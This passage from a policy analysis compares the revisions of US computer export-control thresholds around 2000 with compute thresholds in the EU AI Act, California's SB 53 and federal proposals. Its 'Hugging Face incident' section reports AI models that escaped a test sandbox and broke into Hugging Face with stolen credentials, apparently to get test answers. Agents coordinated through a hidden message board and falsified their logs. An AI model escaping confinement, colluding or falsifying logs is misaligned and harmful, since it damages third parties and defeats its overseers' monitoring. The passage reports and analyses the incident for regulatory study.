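Congress shortened the wait to 60 days for any report the president submitted on or after October 30, 2000. Days after Congress adjourns at the end of a session don't count. If a figure should double every year, a six-month wait adds an error of about 1.4-fold, and a 60-day wait only 1.12-fold. If it should change sixfold a year, as may be true of the compute needed for a given AI ability, the same waits add errors of about 2.4-fold and 1.3-fold. A short waiting period is therefore tolerable even for AI, provided the other stages of a revision are quick.

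The required reports restrained the president very little in practice, though they should have been a greater obstacle than the waiting period, since a full list of military uses takes far longer than 60 days to compile. GAO repeatedly found the reports inadequate, and the thresholds went up anyway. Congress could enforce a waiting period by the calendar, but section 1211 has no provision for what happens if the analysis is poor.

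### Revising the figure on thin evidence

The president's August 2000 report to Congress mentioned only 22 military uses of computers and did not assess what any particular use would mean for national security. GAO pointed out that the government's own source, the 1998 follow-up study, listed 172 uses that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Of these, 47 ran on computers between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range the increase had just opened to civilian buyers.

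The increase to 190,000 MTOPS had an even weaker basis. An association of computer exporters asked for a higher threshold in August 2001. In December the president predicted in a report to Congress that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which came close to 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available by early 2002, and named ten companies that would make them. GAO contacted all ten for *Export Controls* (2002). As of May 2002, only Unisys was producing such a server. Some of the others planned to wait until 2003 or later, and some had no plans to make one. The prediction had come from the industry, and the Commerce Department had not formally studied foreign supply itself.

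The old threshold was not blocking much trade either. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 license applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved all but one. Other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the 33-country forum that coordinates such controls, were still using a threshold of 28,000 MTOPS.

Defense Department officials told GAO that the new threshold was based on the market and on what the administration believed it could control, not on military uses. In terms of the Stanford test, officials were following their estimate of L and no longer considering U. GAO calculated that computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS, the new threshold, met 98 percent of the Defense Department's own military computing needs. A 2001 report by the National Nuclear Security Administration had concluded that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS, one-nineteenth of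 the new threshold, would be of significant use to China's weapons designers.

The Commerce Department replied that it had reviewed the matter thoroughly. The State Department admitted gaps in the justification but thought they didn't matter, because buyers could get the same computing power by linking ordinary machines.

### Clusters and the limits of the score

State's reply concerns a flaw that revising the threshold could not fix. The rules rated each computer separately, while engineers were learning to link many cheap computers into a cluster that works on a single problem. In May 1999 a technical committee advising Commerce reported clusters performing at up to about 70,000 MTOPS. So when the president set the threshold at 28,000 MTOPS the following year, a buyer could assemble two and a half times that performance from parts that needed no license. GAO's report quoted a Lawrence Livermore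 National Laboratory analysis warning that ignoring clusters gives "a false sense of security," and included a photograph of a cluster at a research center in India, a tier 3 country.

The score also had faults for single machines. It depended heavily on a chip's clock rate and left out factors such as how quickly the machine retrieves data from memory. Experts from government, industry and academia met in 1997 to examine the score and found that real performance varied by a factor of 2 relative to it. That error was tolerable when the threshold itself was doubling almost every year. Clusters caused a much larger error, which grew as networks improved.

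How well a cluster could replace a single high-performance computer depended on the task. Experts at the Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that a cluster is harder to operate than to build, and a Defense Department analysis of October 2001 concluded that clusters don't match a single high-performance computer. Goodman and colleagues had explained in 1995 why there is no general answer. Linked machines work well when a task divides into independent pieces, but not when its parts must constantly exchange data. Two systems with the same score can therefore be equally useful for one weapon program and very unequal for another.

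The harm done by the 2002 increase also depends on whether clusters were good enough for most military work. If they were, L had already passed most of the uses of concern, and the government gave up little by raising the threshold. Otherwise, it gave up control over machines that still mattered. The president's report didn't settle the question because it didn't analyze which uses clusters could serve.

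### Replacing the measure

Officials knew about the problem long before they acted on it. In December 2000, GAO recommended that the government assess alternatives to MTOPS. Commerce answered in 2002 that replacing the measure would require a change in the law. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (Fergusson, February 2003) found no consensus on what, if anything, should replace it.

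The Wassenaar countries agreed on a new formula in December 2005, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) added it to US rules on April 24, 2006. The new measure, adjusted peak performance, is a weighted count of trillions of floating-point operations per second. Congress had not amended section 1211 since 2000, and the section still named the old measure, so the change apparently didn't need the new law that Commerce had expected.

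Changing the measure therefore took more than five years from GAO's recommendation, whereas officials had changed the number five times in two and a half years. Changing a measure is harder because it requires agreement on what the old one was supposed to indicate, not just an argument that a number is too low. In this case, the change also required the consent of the other Wassenaar countries.

The threshold kept rising under the new formula. The Wassenaar countries agreed to raise the adjusted-peak-performance threshold in December 2009, but the president's report on the increase reached Congress only in February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. They agreed on another increase in 2015. GAO also continued to object to the evidence after the formula changed. Its *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold*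 (June 2006) found that the justification did not fully address the 1998 act's requirements.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The export score measured how fast a machine could work, while an AI threshold counts the total work done in training. A computer rated at 190,000 MTOPS would take about 1.7 million years to perform 10^25 operations. A developer can reach that total with a few machines over a long time or many over a short time, and the legal count is the same. Linking ordinary computers, which made the export threshold ineffective, therefore doesn't help a developer stay below an AI threshold.

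Distillation is a closer parallel. Officials scored each machine in a cluster separately, although the cluster's power came from the machines combined. Similarly, a distilled model gets much of its ability from compute that most rules count toward a different model. In both cases the rule measures a single unit while the capability comes from several, so changing the threshold doesn't fix the problem.

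The export threshold also needed to rise, which is what industry wanted. Computer makers lost sales whenever it was too low, so they watched it closely, brought officials evidence and asked for increases. This is probably a large part of why the threshold was revised so quickly, and why the 2002 figure was ahead of the market. AI companies have no similar reason to ask for a lower threshold. The 1990s record is good evidence that a government can keep raising a threshold, but much weaker evidence that a government will keep lowering one against the wishes of the companies it covers.

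The Stanford test can be adapted to AI laws, although most of these impose duties rather than restrict who can get a product. L could be the lowest threshold at which an agency can still supervise every model above it, and U the least compute that produces the dangerous ability. Suppose L starts at 10^25 operations and U at 10^26, both invented values. If L rises 4.1-fold a year, the rate at which Kumar and Manning expected the world's AI compute to grow, and U falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the two meet in less than nine months. After that, any threshold low enough to catch the ability would cover more models than the agency could supervise. The agency would then need either more staff or a measure that separates dangerous models from harmless ones better than compute does.

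## The first reviews of AI thresholds in Europe and California

American officials raised the export threshold for computers five times in two and a half years, largely because manufacturers pressed them to. Compute thresholds in AI laws first faced a similar test in 2026, when experts and governments urged the European Commission to update its figure and California's Department of Technology began its first yearly review. By early December, neither the EU nor California had adopted a new number.

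The reason for the delay matters to the wider dispute. If officials can't work out the right figure, the critics have a point, because the link between compute and capability is then too unclear to base a duty on. If officials know the right figure but have no power to change it, the legislature can amend the law. The case for thresholds is weakest if officials have both the knowledge and the power but still leave the figure alone, because that case depends on someone actually revising the thresholds.

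### Europe's figure from 2023

The European threshold of 10^25 operations dates from 2023, when GPT-4, at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25, was among the largest models. In the April MLex article *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months. Bertuzzi calls the issue an early test of whether the AI Act can keep up with the market, and of how a law can adapt while remaining predictable.

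The complaint is mainly that the threshold covers too many models. In 2023 it was about half of GPT-4's training compute. Half of the largest publicly estimated run, Grok 4's 5 × 10^26, would be 2.5 × 10^26, or 25 times the present threshold. Raising it that far would fit the Act's aim of covering the most advanced models, but it would also release some strong models from the presumption. Epoch AI's guess for Claude Opus 4, for example, is 1.5 × 10^26. The Commission would then have to designate such models individually if it still wanted to cover them.

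Missing knowledge explains only part of the delay. A list of known training runs is enough to show that 10^25 no longer singles out the most advanced models, even without a precise estimate of algorithmic progress. Choosing a new number is harder, because developers often keep their compute totals secret and the newest leading models may not be the largest. But Erben and colleagues have already proposed a method for updating the threshold, and the Commission could have made a rough correction first and refined it later.

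A lack of legal power is an even weaker explanation, because the Commission has been able to amend the threshold since August 2024. If a delegated act takes 9 to 18 months, as estimated earlier, one started that month would have taken effect between May 2025 and February 2026, well before enforcement started in August 2026. One started in April 2026, when MLex published its article, would take effect between January and October 2027.

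The remaining explanation is that the Commission chose not to act, or at least not yet, and there are respectable reasons for that choice. Companies had only recently arranged their compliance around 10^25, and a developer wrongly caught by the presumption can rebut it. The Commission may also have wanted to see how the rules worked before changing whom they covered. These reasons were stronger in 2025 than they will be in 2027, because the number of models above the threshold keeps growing. Since the Act requires a change only "when necessary", the Commission doesn't have to say which of these reasons it relied on, if any.

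### What the July 2026 amendments addressed

EU lawmakers amended the AI Act in a regulation of July 8, 2026. Its recitals, which explain the reasons for it, describe "targeted amendments" to address problems in putting the Act into practice, such as late technical standards. The opening recitals also discuss overlaps with product-safety law, relief for medium-sized companies, the definition of a safety component, staff training and the use of sensitive data to detect bias. None of these issues concerns the amount of compute that puts a model in the systemic-risk class.

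The same regulation shows that the EU can update the Act for new technology when it wants to. It adds a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The recitals justify the ban by citing "technological and societal developments" since the Act's adoption, and note that the Act already requires a review of its list of prohibited practices.

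The ban was probably easier to pass because the harm was already happening to identifiable people and lawmakers could describe it without measuring anything. An outdated compute threshold, by contrast, has no obvious victims. It makes developers do unnecessary paperwork and regulators spend time on unremarkable models. If this explanation is right, a threshold needs a fixed review date more than most provisions do, because public pressure is unlikely to prompt a review.

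### Thirty-six people

The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, request access to models, evaluate them, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff.

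If Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 77 models above 10^25 by the end of 2026 is right, each of those people would have about two models to look after. With the same staff and the 165 models they forecast for the end of 2028, each person would have between four and five. Kumar and Manning also expect 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run. If the rule covered only those, the unit would have more than two people per model.

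These ratios somewhat overstate the problem. One company's models usually share a safety framework and much of their documentation, and the 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from only 12 developers. Many older models also need little attention. Still, a serious evaluation for dangerous abilities takes specialists weeks, so the office will have to choose which of the models covered by the law to evaluate. Its staff may already be applying a higher, unpublished threshold of their own.

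Raising the compute threshold would save work, but the Commission would then have to find and designate more of the capable models itself. If it raises the threshold to spare a small team, it should therefore spend some of the saved time on models below the new threshold. Otherwise the rules would cover fewer models unnecessarily but miss more of the capable ones.

The European case so far is a warning to defenders of thresholds, who tend to treat the power to revise a threshold as if the revision had already happened. It gives critics less support, because the threshold drifted away from the frontier in a direction that observers could easily see, and the Commission did not need a stable scaling law to correct it.

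### California's review of its definitions

The California Department of Technology invited anyone to comment through an online form as it prepared its advice on the definitions in SB 53. It also offered information sessions and said it would review only comments received before June 1, 2026. It plans to publish the responses with the senders' names and asks people not to include confidential or proprietary information.

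This openness limits what the department can learn, because developers often regard their training-compute totals as proprietary. To judge whether 10^26 still identifies frontier models, the department would want to know how much compute was used to train the best current models, and whether any of them took less than 10^26. The consultation can collect arguments but is badly suited to collecting these figures. A confidential request to the dozen or so leading developers would probably be more useful than another round of public comments.

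The comment deadline also fell early in a year of rapid change. The report is due seven months after comments closed. If the legislature acts on it in 2027 and the new definition takes effect in January 2028, the gap since the deadline will be 19 months. The table shows the effect of that delay, assuming the evidence submitted by June was fully up to date.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed for an ability | Drift by January 2027 | Drift by January 2028 |
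|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold (lowest recent estimate) | 1.3-fold | 2-fold |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 2.8-fold | 17-fold |

The department can reduce the first of these delays by adding newer evidence of its own, since the law requires it to assess recent developments as well as summarize comments. It cannot reduce the second. California's register of required reports, *Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists a due date of January 1 for every year from 2027 to 2039. It shows no filed reports yet, as expected before the first deadline.

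California's law, SB 53, is also meant to produce better information for later laws. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and public bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may entrench bad policy, while waiting may leave society exposed. The report says the choice of which companies to cover is one of the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years.

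The Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports of critical safety incidents, must publish yearly summaries starting January 1, 2027. The Department of Technology's advice is due the same day, so the department can't count on having the first summary when it writes its first recommendations on the threshold. A more serious problem is that the law requires incident reports only for models above 10^26 operations and merely encourages them for smaller ones. If dangerous abilities spread to models below the threshold, the reporting system is likely to miss the cases that would show the threshold is too high.

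California's officials also lack the Commission's power to change the threshold. Under the vetoed SB 1047 or the July 2025 text of SB 53, the update due by January 1, 2027, would have been binding instead of advisory. Legislators withheld that power, which delayed the earliest realistic change by about a year. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of six in that time.

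### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI had an incident of the kind the law's drafters had in mind. It was testing how well some of its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, which is based on OpenAI's account, the models were confined to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service that fetched software libraries. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved between machines until they reached one with internet access, and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test.

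Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions and stopped the intrusion itself, before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported more details from an investigation by METR, an AI evaluation group. About 1,200 agents (copies of the models working on their own) found a hidden message board where agents left notes for one another, and 700 joined the attack. Agents also falsified parts of their activity logs.

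At a legislative hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. It would be easy to take this for the compute threshold, but the official was referring to the law's definition of a critical safety incident. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, lists four kinds:

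- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

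Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below the billion dollars in the law's definition of catastrophic risk, so only the deception clause could have applied. That clause excludes behavior during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reads the exclusion as covering the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the wording leaves room for doubt. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, whereas the clause concerns deception of the developer, and falsified logs look like an attempt to defeat monitoring. A state that wanted to demand a report could have argued that the exclusion didn't apply, but it would also have had to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

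Legislators chose the narrow definition deliberately. In the same round of amendments that removed the Attorney General's power to update the law's scope, they limited some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm. This limit fits poorly with the law's own findings. California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) calls timely reporting essential so that authorities learn promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety," and an escape that injures nobody is a good example of an emerging risk.

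The incident is of limited use as a test of the compute threshold. If the state had set the threshold at 10^25 operations instead of 10^26, the definition of an incident would have been the same and OpenAI would still not have had to report. The threshold could only have narrowed the duty to report, which covers incidents involving a frontier model. If OpenAI had trained the models with 10^26 operations or fewer, the duty would not have covered even a fatal attack. No public figure shows whether the models were above that threshold.

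State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He may be right, and the bill's audits might have exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's sandbox beforehand. But SB 1047 also had a compute threshold, along with a cost condition, and its first mandatory update was not due until January 2027. Its advantage in July 2026 would have come from stricter duties, not from a better way to revise the threshold.

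OpenAI then asked California for a stricter law, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wanted developers to strengthen security throughout a model's development and to monitor their models for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. This partly qualifies the lesson of the export controls, where companies pressed only for looser rules. After an embarrassing failure, a company may support a wider duty that it expects to face anyway. But OpenAI's reported proposal concerned what covered developers must do, which takes much less political effort than arguing over which of its rivals the law should cover.

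### The governor's report

Governor Newsom responded with an order to state agencies, which LAist reported on September 18 in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The Government Operations Agency published its report on November 18, after consulting the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

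The California governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. It recommends that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and expand incident reporting. The state could also order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

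None of these headline recommendations sets a new compute figure, but they make the choice of figure more important. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, so a misplaced threshold does limited damage. If the legislature limited the shutdown power to models that meet the current definition of a frontier model, the state could not use it on a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations. If the legislature required independent testing for every AI company, it would burden thousands of developers whose models nobody suspects of being dangerous. Setting baseline standards for everyone and requiring testing only for models flagged by an initial filter would avoid both problems.

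The agency delivered its report only two months after the governor's order, so officials can work quickly when they have a reason to. But neither they nor the Department of Technology can change the statute. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with the legislature on the November recommendations, starting in January. The department's advice on definitions is due at the same time, so legislators could settle the duties and the threshold together.

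California's main problem has therefore been that its reviewers can't change the threshold, because legislators refused in 2025 to delegate that power. Legislators have seemed more willing to act since July. The main weakness may now be a lack of information, because reviewers who can't obtain developers' compute totals have little basis for choosing a better threshold.

### The dispute over 10^25 in Washington

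While European governments were asking for the 10^25 threshold to be updated, Anthropic was recommending that Congress adopt the same figure. Its proposal, made since June 2026, is for federal safety rules to cover large developers' models of 10^25 operations or more, a tenth of the usual American threshold. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on November 30. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he said that the figure is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations of leading models, and that the cost of complying would favor rich laboratories over smaller rivals.

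Sacks has a good point about startups if a rule relies on compute alone. A run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024. If a dollar has since bought 49 percent more computing each year, the same run now costs about $3 million, which many young companies can afford. But a rule limited to large developers would exempt them, as long as it defined "large" by revenue or total spending rather than compute. The objection would then apply mainly to companies just above the size limit.

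The hundredfold gap shows that 10^25 operations is far from the frontier, which matters if the law is meant to cover only the leaders, but it doesn't show that models at 10^25 are harmless. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, 10^25 operations now achieve what took 3.6 × 10^26 two years ago, not far below the estimate for Grok 3. At Gundlach and colleagues' rate of 2.1-fold a year, they achieve what took 4.4 × 10^25 two years ago, slightly more than the estimate for GPT-4o. Tests of dangerous abilities are needed to decide whether either level justifies regulation.

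Combining a low compute threshold with a company-size condition would also address a weakness in the current state laws. A large company can stay below 10^26 while training a very capable small model through distillation or extra reasoning training. A 10^25 threshold with a size condition would cover more of these models without covering small firms. It would still miss a dangerous model from a small developer and cover many ordinary models from large ones. Those errors are tolerable if crossing the threshold requires only a report and a few tests, but much less so if it requires a full outside audit of every model.

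Congress has the power to choose either figure, and more data on training runs would only partly settle the argument. Sacks judges a threshold by its distance from the frontier, while a low figure for large developers makes sense if the aim is to find dangerous abilities wherever those companies develop them. Legislators can't say whether 10^25 is outdated or prudent until they decide which purpose the law serves.

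Their decision would also affect California, whose Department of Technology must follow federal definitions where it can. If Congress adopted 10^25, the department could recommend a tenfold cut in California's threshold even if its own review found no reason for one.
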